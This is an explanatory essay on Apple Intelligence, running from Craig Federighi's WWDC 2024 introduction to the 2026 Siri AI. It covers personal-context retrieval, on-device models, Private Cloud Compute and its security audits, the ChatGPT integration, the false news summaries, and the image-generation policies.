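# Craig Federighi's introduction of Apple Intelligence at WWDC 2024

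## What Apple announced in June 2024 and what it meant by "personal intelligence"

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems for iPhone, iPad and Mac. The company announced them on 10 June 2024 in the keynote of its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), a week-long annual event for software developers. Craig Federighi made most of the case for them. As Apple's senior vice president in charge of software engineering since 2012, he is responsible for the operating systems and regularly presents new versions at the company's events.

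A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce new text, images or sound. A large language model is a generative model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made such models famous in late 2022, and by mid-2024 Apple still had nothing comparable. On the day of the keynote, TechRadar's *WWDC 2024 live blog* (2024) noted that Google and Samsung had already put generative AI at the centre of their launches, and concluded that Apple needed to catch up. Smith (2024), in *The biggest announcements from Apple's most important event of the year*, called Siri, which Apple had offered since 2011, the laughingstock of voice assistants. Investors had also moved towards AI, and RedShark News' *Apple Intelligence shines at WWDC 2024* (2024) remarked that the chip maker Nvidia stood to overtake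 Apple in market value.

### The keynote in order

The Apple Intelligence segment starts a little over an hour into Apple's *Keynote (ASL)*, the official video and transcript, and lasted nearly 40 minutes by AppleInsider's count.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, opened it, and the design principles are his. The new features had to be powerful enough to help with what matters to the user, intuitive, deeply integrated into the products, grounded in the user's personal context, and private from the ground up. He singled out personal context as the most important and gave examples of it: the user's routine, relationships and communications. "Together, all of this goes beyond artificial intelligence. It's personal intelligence," he said, and handed over to Federighi. (Two years later Federighi put much the same list forward as his own. Helpful AI, Apple (2026) quotes him as saying, must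 be deeply integrated, grounded in personal context and private at every step.)

Federighi first described what the system could do with language, images and actions inside apps, and then its architecture, which combined models on the device, an index of the user's data, and special servers for heavier requests. Four colleagues gave the demonstrations. Kelsey Peterson showed Siri, and Justin Titi showed the writing tools, email summaries and sorting of notifications. Cyrus Irani made custom emoji and cartoon-like pictures, and Sebastien Marineau-Mes covered sketches in the Notes app and the editing and searching of photos. Federighi then returned to announce that Siri and the writing tools could pass requests to ChatGPT with the user's permission. He described the tools outside developers could use to connect their apps, and closed by calling Apple Intelligence "AI for the rest of us".

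He said people could try Apple Intelligence in US English that summer, and a beta version would reach users in the autumn, with some features, languages and platforms following "over the course of the next year". ChatGPT would arrive by the end of 2024. Peterson said that only some of the Siri features she demonstrated would be available from the start. These were its new look, its ability to understand stumbled sentences, typed requests and help with device settings. Its ability to read the screen, act inside apps and draw on the owner's messages and mail would come the following year.

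Apple kept the autumn date, releasing the first features on 28 October 2024, according to its list of announcements. It did not release the personal Siri until 14 September 2026, as part of a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI.

The features needed an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later, so the standard iPhone 15, then less than a year old, could not run them. AppleInsider reports that Apple's executives explained in a talk after the keynote that older chips lacked the computing power and would use too much energy.

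### What the phrase means

Cook's phrase "personal intelligence" covered all five principles, which makes it closer to a slogan than a definition. The press release is more exact, describing a system that "combines the power of generative models with personal context" (Apple, 2024). Federighi explained that when a request comes in, the system looks up relevant items in the owner's data and gives them to the model along with the request. The personalization therefore comes from what the model receives, and Apple did not propose to train a separate model on each owner's data.

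Personal intelligence differs from a general chatbot, a personalised recommender and the older Siri. A general chatbot answers from its training, from the web if it has access, and from whatever the user types. It needs the flight number before it can say when Mom's flight lands. A personalised recommender, such as the one behind a shop's suggestions, uses personal data to guess at the user's taste and rank a catalogue. But one of Apple's own examples, "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", has a single right answer, and the system has to find Jamie's message to get it. The older Siri could ring a contact or read out an appointment, but the user had to know roughly where a fact was kept. Peterson promised a Siri that could find something even when the user had forgotten whether it came in an email, a text or a shared note.

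Federighi's argument for building such a system runs in four steps, though he did not number them:

1. Chat tools have broad knowledge of the world but "know very little about you or your needs".
2. The most helpful assistance depends on the user's personal context.
3. Nobody should have to hand that context over to be stored and analysed in someone else's AI cloud.
4. The system therefore has to be built into the device, which already holds the data.

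The conclusion is less strict than it sounds, since Federighi went on to introduce Apple's own servers for requests too demanding for a phone. He needed a place for the data that the owner could trust as much as the device. Whether Apple built one is a technical question. The claims about helpfulness and chat tools can be checked against what assistants have done since, starting with Federighi's main example.

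### The meeting and the school play

Federighi gave the example of a colleague moving one of his meetings to late afternoon, leaving him to wonder whether he would still get to his daughter's play on time. He said the system would draw on who his daughter is, the play details she sent several days earlier, the time and place of the meeting, and the predicted traffic between the office and the theatre. According to AppleInsider, a similar example in the later talk, about a son's baseball game, also included how the parent travels.

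| Fact the system needs | Where it probably lies | A way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who "my daughter" is | Contacts, or names and labels in Photos | Picks another child, and so the wrong messages |
| When and where the play is | A text or email from days ago, perhaps with a flyer attached | Takes the dress rehearsal for the performance, or misses a later correction |
| When the meeting now ends | The calendar, or an email proposing the change | Reads the old slot because the owner has not accepted the new one |
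| Where the meeting is | The calendar entry | Assumes the usual office |
| How the owner will travel | Past habits, or nowhere at all | Assumes a car |
| How long the journey takes at that hour | A maps service, outside the owner's own data | Uses the traffic now instead of the traffic at the end of the meeting |

The remaining reasoning is simple arithmetic: he arrives on time if the end of the meeting plus the travel time is no later than the start of the play. Suppose the meeting now ends at 5.30, the drive takes 40 minutes and the play starts at 6.00. He will be ten minutes late. If a system uses the old calendar slot, ending at 3.30, its answer will be that he has almost two hours to spare, which is useless even though every other fact behind it is correct.

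Needing several facts also makes an error more likely. Using invented rates for illustration, if a system finds each of the six facts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only about 74% of the time. At 99% each, it gets all six right about 94% of the time. Some errors are harmless (a traffic forecast that is off by five minutes will usually not change the answer), but a product that retrieves single facts well may still do noticeably worse on the kind of question Federighi chose.

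The errors in the table are also realistic. Google launched a rival feature in January 2026, and its *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes known problems, some of which resemble those in the school play example. Google's model sometimes placed an upcoming deadline in the past, and it mistook a mother for a grandmother because of ambiguous emails. It tended to treat a confirmation email as proof that an event took place, so it missed cancellations. It also sometimes failed to retrieve all the relevant information.

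Mistakes would have been easier to catch in Peterson's demonstration. She asked when her mother's flight would land, then what the lunch plan was, then how long the drive from the airport would take. Because she got a separate answer to each question, she could have caught a wrong restaurant before it affected the drive estimate. Federighi's question has a single yes-or-no answer, and a wrong "yes" looks the same as a right one unless the assistant shows the facts it used.

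There is some evidence that Apple eventually got this kind of retrieval to work. A writer for Cult of Mac (2026) tried Apple's own examples for Siri AI with personal details substituted, and nearly all of them worked as well as Apple had shown. This was one person's test of an early beta, using types of question that Apple had picked. The result is better than the compounding arithmetic might suggest, but it is weak evidence about questions that chain six facts together.

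### Does the most useful help need personal context?

For questions like the one about the play, the answer is yes almost by definition, because they are about the owner's life. The claim is more interesting, but doubtful, when applied to help in general. Federighi gave counterexamples within the hour, when he introduced the ChatGPT connection. He suggested asking for menu ideas using fresh fish and garden vegetables, plants that would suit a deck, and a bedtime story about butterflies and riddles. The user types in or photographs any details these requests need, and the rest is general knowledge.

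Some users seem to want world knowledge more than personal context. A writer at 9to5Mac, a self-described casual user of AI, had three main wishes for the new Siri: world knowledge, proper conversation, and consistency across devices. Personal context was not among them. One writer's list is weak evidence, but Apple's own product moved in the same direction. When Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, it offered "broad world knowledge" alongside personal context, with answers from the web on almost any subject. In 2024 Peterson said Siri received 1.5 billion voice requests a day, but she did not say how many of them concerned the user's own affairs.

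The better case for Federighi's claim comes from requests that anyone could answer passably but that an assistant with personal context can answer better. In a test described by 9to5Mac, the journalist Joanna Stern asked Siri AI on a beach trip what souvenirs to buy for her children. It used her messages to work out what they liked, and she called the suggestions "pretty dead-on". Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives Google's example of buying tyres at a shop counter. He concedes that any chatbot can look up the tyre size for a given minivan, but with access to his photos, Google's assistant Gemini also suggested tyres to suit the family's road trips and found his number plate.

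Personal context can also make an answer worse. Venkatachary describes a model that plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or recommends only running socks because a marathon is coming up. Woodward describes a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course but doesn't care for golf and goes there for a son. Federighi's claim is therefore too broad. Personal context is indispensable for questions about one's own affairs, but it only often improves other answers and sometimes makes them worse. That is enough to justify building a system that uses personal context, though the system also needs world knowledge to be a good assistant.

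### What chat tools know about their users

Federighi's remark that chat tools "know very little about you" was roughly fair to ChatGPT in June 2024 but already too strong for Google's chatbot. Nine months earlier, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) had announced that Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, could search a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. In Google's example of a trip to the Grand Canyon, Bard would find dates in Gmail that suited everyone, look up flights and hotels, and give directions to the airport. This is similar to Peterson's airport demonstration. OpenAI had begun testing a memory feature in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024), but only with a small share of users, and it stored only what came up in conversation.

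The gap then closed quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. That August it demonstrated ChatGPT planning a day from a user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is inside your Gmail inbox and reviewing your calendar*. By 2026 OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may use to personalise an answer. Even the school play example became feasible. The meeting would normally be in a work calendar and the daughter's message in a private inbox, and ChatGPT has been able to read both kinds of account in the same conversation since 28 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Google even named its own feature Personal Intelligence. When Siri AI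 appeared, RedShark News found its ability to retrieve information unremarkable for anyone who had used another assistant.

This also contradicts a prediction that John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of machine learning, made after the 2024 keynote. He argued that Apple's attention to privacy let it use a great deal of personal information that other chatbots, in AppleInsider's paraphrase, "wouldn't even touch". Other chatbots have since used such information with the user's permission. Both OpenAI, in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), and Woodward stress that the connections are off until the user turns them on.

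Apple keeps an advantage in the range of personal data its assistant can read. Stern's answer about souvenirs came from the Messages app, and another drew on voicemail. Woodward listed Gemini's sources at launch as Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. If the daughter texted the details of the play from her iPhone, an assistant connected only to a mailbox would probably miss them. Cult of Mac says no competitor can offer this access to a person's whole digital life, and that some would call it anticompetitive. Apple makes the iPhone's operating system and decides what other companies' assistants may read on it, so Apple is responsible for some of what those assistants don't know about iPhone owners.

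Now that rivals can read mail and calendars, Federighi's case depends much more on his objection to the cloud. Google accepts his view of context but draws the opposite conclusion. Woodward argues that the data are already on Google's servers, so users need not send anything sensitive elsewhere. Federighi's reply, in effect, was that a company can change what it does with data on its own servers. For example, in Google's 2023 announcement, Pinsky promised that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive, and that Google would not train Bard on it. In October 2026 Google added a note to that announcement. For people who turn on certain newer features, and depending on their settings, Google can now use some of that data to train generative models, and human reviewers may see it in limited circumstances.

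## On-device models, Private Cloud Compute and the privacy promise

Federighi proposed doing most of the work on the owner's device and the rest on servers whose software outsiders could inspect, so that owners would not have to rely on a company's policy.

### The path of a request

Federighi's account in Apple's keynote comes to three steps:

1. The semantic index, a store on the device that organises the owner's data by meaning, supplies the relevant items to go with the request.
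2. Software on the device checks whether a local model can cope.
3. If not, the device sends the request, with only the data the task needs, to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for larger models.

A keyword search for "play" would miss a message that reads "curtain up at six on Thursday", but a search by meaning might find it. Indexes for searching by meaning usually represent each item as a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers.

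The index affects privacy as well as accuracy, because any personal data sent to a server is part of the prompt. If the index retrieves ten messages when two would do, the other eight may leave the device too. Keeping Federighi's promise to send only relevant data therefore depends on accurate retrieval.

He called on-device processing the cornerstone of the system, but some fairly simple tasks need a server. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced which features of a 2025 version of macOS contacted Apple's servers. Proofreading, rewriting, changes of tone and image generation all ran on the Mac. Summaries of a selected text, lists, tables and suggested email replies went to the servers. The system makes this choice in the background without telling the user, and it has no setting that restricts it to local models. (The researchers also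 write that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to the servers. Their own results contradict this, since the automatic previews in the inbox ran locally.)

### The model on the device

In its research post of June 2024, Apple (2024) describes an on-device language model with about 3 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. In a technical report the following month, Apple gave a more exact count of 2.73 billion. The memory they need is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes:

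- At 16 bits per weight, 2.73 billion × 16 / 8 is about 5.5 GB.
- At the 3.7 bits per weight that Apple used in its products, 2.73 billion × 3.7 / 8 is about 1.3 GB.

Apple fit the model within its memory limit by storing approximate weights. For most of the model, it replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 shared values, which takes four bits to record. Some layers use only two bits per weight. Apple found that it could go down to an average of 3.5 bits without much loss of quality, but stopped at 3.7 because that already met the limit.

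The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Apple's engineers as saying that they compressed the model to fit the supported devices. The iPhone 15 Pro has 8 GB of memory and the standard iPhone 15 has 6 GB, though Apple does not advertise these figures. The uncompressed model would have filled most of the memory on either phone. The compressed model would fit on both, but on the standard phone it would have to share 6 GB with the operating system, open apps, other models and its own intermediate results. Apple's executives also cited computing power and energy, so memory is probably not the whole explanation. But Apple Intelligence supports the M1, a chip from 2020, and excludes the standard iPhone 15, which came out in 2023. Every M1 machine has at least 8 GB, which suggests that memory was a major reason for the cut-off.

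On an iPhone 15 Pro, Apple measured a delay of about 0.6 milliseconds per prompt token (a word or piece of a word) and an output speed of 30 tokens per second. At those rates, a 1,000-token prompt, enough for a few emails, would take about 0.6 seconds to process, and a 150-token answer would take five seconds to write.

Apple makes up for the model's small size by specialising it with adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train for one task while leaving the main model unchanged. *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, compares an adapter to a "diff", a programmer's list of changes to a file, and notes that it makes the model worse at general tasks. An adapter typically takes up tens of megabytes, so a phone can hold one main model and swap adapters as the task changes. Apple also uses adapters to repair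 the damage from compression. It first trains a general repair adapter, using about 0.15% as much training data as the main model, and then builds each feature's adapter on top of it.

Apple also used the summary adapter to correct a fault in the small model, which tended to follow instructions or answer questions in a message instead of summarising it. This was a problem because the system processes emails written by other people. The server model did not have this fault, so Apple added the server model's summaries of such messages to the adapter's training data.

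### Apple's tests of its models

Apple's 2024 evaluations are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced all the rivals in them. For the main test, Apple collected 1,393 prompts covering tasks such as writing, coding, reasoning and summarising. Several human raters compared each pair of anonymous answers. The on-device model won 47.7% of its comparisons with Phi-3-mini, a somewhat larger model from Microsoft. This was more than it lost, and the rest were ties. Apple's server model won just over half of its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and tied another 27.4%. Apple also tested the server model against the stronger GPT-4, but left GPT-4 off the list of models with which the server model "compares favorably".

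Apple ran these comparisons at 16 bits per weight and without adapters, so the raters judged the 5.5 GB model, not the compressed one on people's phones. Apple reports that the repair adapters bring the compressed model much closer to the original, which is reassuring but doesn't show how the compressed model compares with rivals.

The summary test was closer to what the product does. Graders employed by Apple marked summaries of emails, messages and notifications on readability, completeness, faithfulness to the original, format and harmfulness. A "poor" mark on any of these made the whole summary poor. Apple's model with its adapter did best overall against three open models. But for messages, about one in six summaries from even the best of the four models was rated poor, a high rate for a feature meant to save people from reading the original.

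Dittmar and colleagues, working independently of Apple, found a way to send the server model their own questions and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. It scored slightly below Apple's official figures.

### From the 2025 models to those built with Google

Apple (2025) kept the on-device model at about 3 billion weights but trained it to work at 2 bits per weight, which cuts the memory for the weights to roughly 0.75 GB. The new models also accepted images as input, and app developers got direct access to the on-device model. Apple said both its models matched or beat open models of similar size.

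In June 2026 Apple introduced five models that it had built with Google:

| Model | Size or main use | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion weights | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion weights, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | On Apple's most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | General server model | Servers with Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Creating and editing images | Servers with Apple's chips |
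| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres |

The larger on-device model has the same memory problem, since its 20 billion weights need 5 GB even at 2 bits each. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps its photos and apps, and loads only the parts that suit the current prompt into memory. Many large models switch parts for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model loads a set of parts once per prompt and changes it only occasionally.

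Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 23.3%. The gap was much wider for AFM 3 Cloud, at 64.7% to 8.7%. These comparisons with Apple's own earlier models are evidence of rapid improvement, but they don't show how Apple's models compare with OpenAI's or Google's.

It is less clear how much of the new models is Google's Gemini. Stan (2026) writes of a custom Gemini model in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, while Apple says it uses the technologies behind Gemini. Federighi said "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none", as quoted in MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He also told reporters that no Gemini app code runs on the iPhone, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. If so, Apple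 has not simply rebranded Google's assistant. But Apple's models could still draw heavily on Gemini, since Federighi was talking about Google's products, not how Apple trained its own models.

### How a device decides whether to trust a server

Federighi argued that a server can keep a user's data without the user noticing. Only the server's owner can see the software it runs, so nobody outside can verify a promise about the data or tell if the practice changes later. But independent experts can obtain and study the iPhone's software, and he wanted the same to be true of servers.

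Publishing the software is not enough, though, because a company could publish one program and run another. Encryption alone does not help either. Apple can carry an iMessage without being able to read it, but a model has to read a request to answer it. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post that accompanied the 2024 announcement, the company's security engineers describe the following solution:

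1. Apple computes a digital fingerprint of every piece of code that runs on the servers. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint.
2. Apple enters the fingerprints in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection.
3. Each server has a security chip that vouches for the software the server is running and holds the keys for decrypting requests.
4. Before sending anything, the user's device compares the server's fingerprints with the log.
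5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can decrypt it.

Federighi was describing the last two steps when he said an iPhone will "refuse to talk to" a server with unlogged software. Such a server never receives a request it can read.

Apple calls the servers' processing stateless, meaning that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, not even in logs or for debugging. The software deletes the data after sending the answer, and each restart makes anything left on the server's disk unreadable. Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server, so its staff have no ordinary way to look at a request in progress.

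Another set of measures hides the user's identity. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which can see the user's internet address but cannot read the request. Apple's servers can read the request but do not receive the address. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, this separation fails if the two companies pool what they know. It also does not help if the request names the user, as a question about a family's plans easily might.

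Outsiders can check much of this by downloading the server software, comparing it with the log and running a version of it on a Mac. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a device may send data to servers running a release before outside researchers can inspect it. Apple also publishes only part of the source code that programmers wrote. The rest is available only in compiled form, which is much harder to read. Researchers cannot compile the published source into an identical program, so they cannot be sure that it matches the released software.

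The log only ties Apple to a particular program, so someone also has to confirm that this program deletes the data. The hardware requires even more trust, because users cannot inspect a data centre themselves and have to rely on outsiders. Apple says a third-party observer monitors its checks on new servers, and Apple (2026) has published an assurance report in which the auditors Ernst & Young examined its claims about the controls over setting up the system.

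### What security researchers found

The first outside assessments were based on little information. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design a bold step forward with flaws, but it was based solely on Apple's post.

Dittmar and colleagues had much more. They took apart the software on a Mac and an iPhone, and experimented on the live service between December 2025 and March 2026. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes, but found several departures from it. They all concern the digital tokens with which a device proves its right to use the service. A device holds one long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, which it spends on requests. The researchers found that:

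- they could use a "one-time" token between two and five times;
- the service accepted a long-lived token and one-time tokens from different Macs, although Apple's documentation describes a check that they belong together;
- the service did not check the signature on the long-lived token, although Apple's published source code contains such a check.

These flaws mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses its servers. Another finding is more relevant to privacy. Each one-time token comes with an extra value that can link it to the long-lived token, revealing which requests came from the same device. An attacker would need both tokens and the extra value, and only the server that processes the request receives all three.

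None of this is evidence that Apple stores or reads requests. The answers also did not depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers do not keep them, but this is fairly weak evidence, since a server could keep a copy of every request without using it in later answers. The missing signature check is the most important result for Federighi's argument, because a researcher who only read the published source would have been wrong about the live service. But outsiders found the discrepancy, and they could not have run a comparable study on an ordinary cloud service.

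### The move into Google's data centres

In 2024 Federighi said that Apple had specially created all these servers around its own chips. For the 2026 models, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its most demanding tasks would run on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, the first time it had extended the system to another company's data centres. NVIDIA has confirmed the arrangement.

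Apple's five requirements for the system, including stateless processing and software that outsiders can verify, stay the same. But Apple no longer makes all the hardware or runs the data center. It relies on confidential computing, a set of chip features that shield a running program from the machine's operator, and adds its own protections. It keeps a tamper-evident register of the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak data, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. Apple also controls that software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. If the design works, Google hosts the machines but cannot read the data they process.

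In June 2026 Apple wrote that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview, and it promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme for later in the year. According to MacTechNews, Federighi repeated that month that researchers could continuously verify the system. This was still partly a plan for the servers in Google's data centres, and the experiments by Dittmar and colleagues ended before Apple announced their use.

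### ChatGPT and Elon Musk's objection

None of these protections covers the questions Siri passes to ChatGPT, which leave Apple's system for OpenAI's. Federighi promised that Apple's system would ask before sharing any information, including photos. He also said that people could use ChatGPT without an account and that their requests would not be logged. Apple's 2024 press release added that OpenAI's data policies apply to anyone who connects a ChatGPT account.

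On the day of the keynote, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple built OpenAI into the operating system. He called such an integration "an unacceptable security violation". He wrote that Apple had "no clue what's actually going on" once it handed data to OpenAI, and that it was "selling you down the river".

Andrew Griffin, who interviewed Federighi for The Independent that September, replied that Musk's posts were based on a misunderstanding. Almost all the new features used Apple's own models. Users had to agree before anything went to OpenAI, which received only the content of the request and had promised not to store it or link it to a person. Companies could also turn off the OpenAI feature on phones they managed, so Musk could have addressed his worry about his own firms without a ban.

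Federighi spoke of "unnecessary muddying of the waters". He took the uproar as a sign of how much people care about privacy, and said that security experts who had studied Apple's work were calling it a breakthrough. That is a fair defence of Private Cloud Compute, but it doesn't address Musk's complaint, which was about what happens at OpenAI.

Griffin refuted the suggestion that building ChatGPT into the operating system gives OpenAI free access to the phone, but not Musk's point about what happens to data after Apple hands it over. Apple controls what it sends and has OpenAI's promise about the rest, but an iPhone cannot check OpenAI's software against a public log before sending a question. Federighi had told the keynote audience that nobody outside a company can verify that kind of promise. The permission request lets users decide whether to accept the promise anyway.

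## How Apple limited writing, images and actions in apps

In 2024 Apple deliberately limited its own models to editing text, drawing cartoons and, later, carrying out actions that apps had declared in advance. Requests for general knowledge or original prose went to ChatGPT. Federighi and John Giannandrea explained the reasons for these limits in their talk after the keynote.

### The reliability argument

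Federighi called chatbots the most open-ended way of using AI, and therefore the most likely to expose its weaknesses, according to AppleInsider. Apple had instead picked a set of uses that it expected to work. "We're not taking this teenager and telling it to go fly an airplane," he said, as quoted in Mashable's *Apple on why ‘Apple Intelligence’ isn’t a chatbot* (2024). Heise online remarked that the host, the YouTuber Justine Ezarik, whom Apple had hired, asked no uncomfortable questions.

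The next evening, in The Talk Show's *Live From WWDC 2024* (2024), the blogger John Gruber complained that language models never admit to not knowing something. Giannandrea agreed, adding that they also "double down" on what they have said. He said Apple had therefore tried to "corral this technology to do what it's really good at doing", and had no feature that would write a college essay about the world. For each feature, he said, Apple had debated internally whether the technology was ready for real users. When Gruber brought up the advice to stick cheese to a pizza with glue, which had appeared in Google's AI search answers a few weeks earlier, he was told that Apple did not have that feature.

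The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A model makes more mistakes on some tasks than on others, so a company can partly control the error rate by choosing the tasks. With an open text box, the user chooses them instead. But the harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone notices it in time, and Apple's features differ greatly in how likely that is.

Tim Cook told The Washington Post that he expected Apple Intelligence to be very high quality, but said "in all honesty that's short of 100 percent", according to TechRadar's *'I would never claim that it’s 100%'*.

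### Editing text and composing it

Writing Tools, the system-wide text feature, has three functions. Rewrite offers alternative versions of a passage and can make it friendlier, more professional or more concise. Proofread suggests corrections to grammar, word choice and sentence structure, and explains each one. The user can accept them one at a time or all at once. Summarize pulls out the key points, for example to put at the top of a long project update. Any app that uses Apple's standard text fields gets the tools automatically, according to Apple's *Platforms State of the Union*, the conference's technical presentation for developers.

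Editing someone's text is a narrower task than composing because the draft already contains the facts. If an email gives a meeting time of three on Thursday, the model only has to keep that detail, and the writer, who knows what the email should say, can spot a mistake before sending it. Asking for a history of the village hall is riskier because the model has to supply the facts and the person asking may not know them. Apple left that kind of writing to ChatGPT, with a warning that it can make things up.

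The boundary between editing and composing is a little blurred. In the keynote, Justin Titi suggested having an invitation rewritten as a poem, which is close to composing. Smart Reply drafts a whole answer to an email, but it first finds the email's questions and asks the user to choose the answers, so the facts still come from the user. Edits can also introduce errors. For example, shortening "I can't promise Thursday" to "I can't do Thursday" changes the meaning.

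Harmful content was also easier to handle because the tools worked on text the user had already written. Giannandrea told Gruber that most language models will probably refuse to explain how to hot-wire a car. But a word processor that refuses to proofread an article about car theft is a bad word processor, and the writer may be protesting against car theft. Apple's executives said they had involved ethicists in setting the limits. Their position was that the software should not introduce or amplify harm, but should remain the user's tool.

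### The false headlines

Giannandrea gave summarisation as an example of a task that was ready. He said it had once been an open research problem but was now "essentially solved" with guardrails and careful work.

In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone summary of its news alerts. The summary falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Apple's software had combined three BBC alerts into one notification and summarized the other two correctly. A month earlier it had summarized a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu as news of his arrest. In January 2025 the BBC reported two more errors. One summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final, and another said Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a different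 tennis player.

Summarising an alert is probably harder than summarising an email, the case Giannandrea mentioned, though it looks easier. An alert is already a summary, so it has few spare words and little context, and dropping "warrant" or "final" changes the fact. The reader also has no draft of their own to compare with the result, and the feature is meant to save them from opening the original. Worse, the false sentence appeared under the BBC's name.

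Apple had some warning, since its own graders had marked about one in six message summaries as poor. Even if a much better model got only 1% of summaries wrong, someone who received 20 a day would see a false one about every five days.

Apple first responded in January 2025 by promising to make it clearer which notifications were summaries. iOS 18.3, released later that month, turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicised the rest. Apple restored news summaries as an option in iOS 26 that September, warning users that summarising may change the meaning of a headline and that they should verify the information. Apple was honest about this limitation, but the warning does not make the summaries more accurate, and a reader who has to check each one against the original saves no time.

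The episode is a serious problem for the reliability argument, because Apple had picked a narrow task and tested it, yet had to partly withdraw the feature within about three months of releasing it.

### Cartoons instead of photographs

Apple limited Image Playground, its image generator, to the Animation, Illustration and Sketch styles. Users could base a picture on someone in their photo library, and Federighi suggested they send their mother an image of herself in a superhero's cape.

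Giannandrea said Apple left out photorealism because "you don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes", meaning convincing fake pictures of real people. He added that the first version didn't need it and that plenty of other tools could do it, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*. Federighi wanted "no confusion" about whether a picture was real. He told The Independent in September 2024 that if he were more talented, he could draw a cartoon of the interviewer, and nobody would take it as proof that the interviewer had done what it showed.

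The style limit was a useful safeguard because a cartoon is poor evidence that something happened. Anyone who saw the picture could recognize the style without a label or special software, and the style survived cropping and screenshots. A cartoon could still be cruel to the person in it.

Apple may also have had a technical reason to avoid photorealistic images. The 2024 images came from a model small enough to run on the device, with separate adapters for different styles, and a misshapen hand is less noticeable in a sketch than in a photograph. This is a guess, because Apple's executives talked only about misuse, but later events make it more plausible.

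Photographs were a harder case, because the new Clean Up tool in Photos removes an unwanted object and fills the gap with invented detail. Gruber's guests called this a "super fine line". Apple had debated intensely how far to go in decluttering a photo, and it recorded the change in the photo's metadata, the information stored with the image. In October 2024 Federighi told Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal that Apple wanted to help provide "accurate information, not fantasy", and that he was concerned about whether people could still rely on photographs as a record of reality. Apple had debated whether to make it easy to remove even a water bottle, but agreed to take what he called a small step because many people wanted to remove details that did not change the meaning of what had happened.

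### Photorealism and the hidden watermark

On 8 June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that Image Playground would make pictures in "virtually any style", including photorealistic ones. The new model runs on Private Cloud Compute, which fits the guess that Image Playground had made cartoons partly because its on-device model was small. In 2024 Apple had told developers that people could make as many images as they liked because their own devices did the work. The server version has a daily limit, which most paid iCloud+ plans raise.

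The Photos app gained two tools and a stronger Clean Up. Extend adds invented scenery around the edge of a picture, and Spatial Reframing shifts the viewpoint as if the photographer had stood somewhere else. According to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the app will not alter the main subject's face, Clean Up cannot remove that subject, and Extend works only once, adding 25%.

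Even so, these edits can involve much more than removing a water bottle. A TechRadar writer watched Clean Up remove a chair and a toy bear from a picture of a small boy. The software filled in the hidden part of his leg and added a sock, so viewers can't tell whether he was really wearing one.

Apple's new safeguard was SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. People cannot see the signal it hides in an image's pixels, but a detector can read it. Google says the signal survives cropping, compression and filters. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, in an article reposted by TechYes (2026), suggests that SynthID is why Apple changed its mind about photorealism. Apple's earlier metadata labels used its own system, which, as far as she knew, no other major platform had adopted.

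The watermark arrived about six weeks after the editing tools. Apple announced in June that generated images and edited photos would include it automatically, but MacStories' *Three Features Coming to Photos This Fall via Apple Intelligence* reported that the photo edits would have only a metadata label at first. The new Photos features came out with iOS 27 in September. Chawake's *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (2026) reported that the SynthID watermark followed in iOS 27.2 in the last week of October. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) adds that older pictures receive it only if their owner edits them again after the update.

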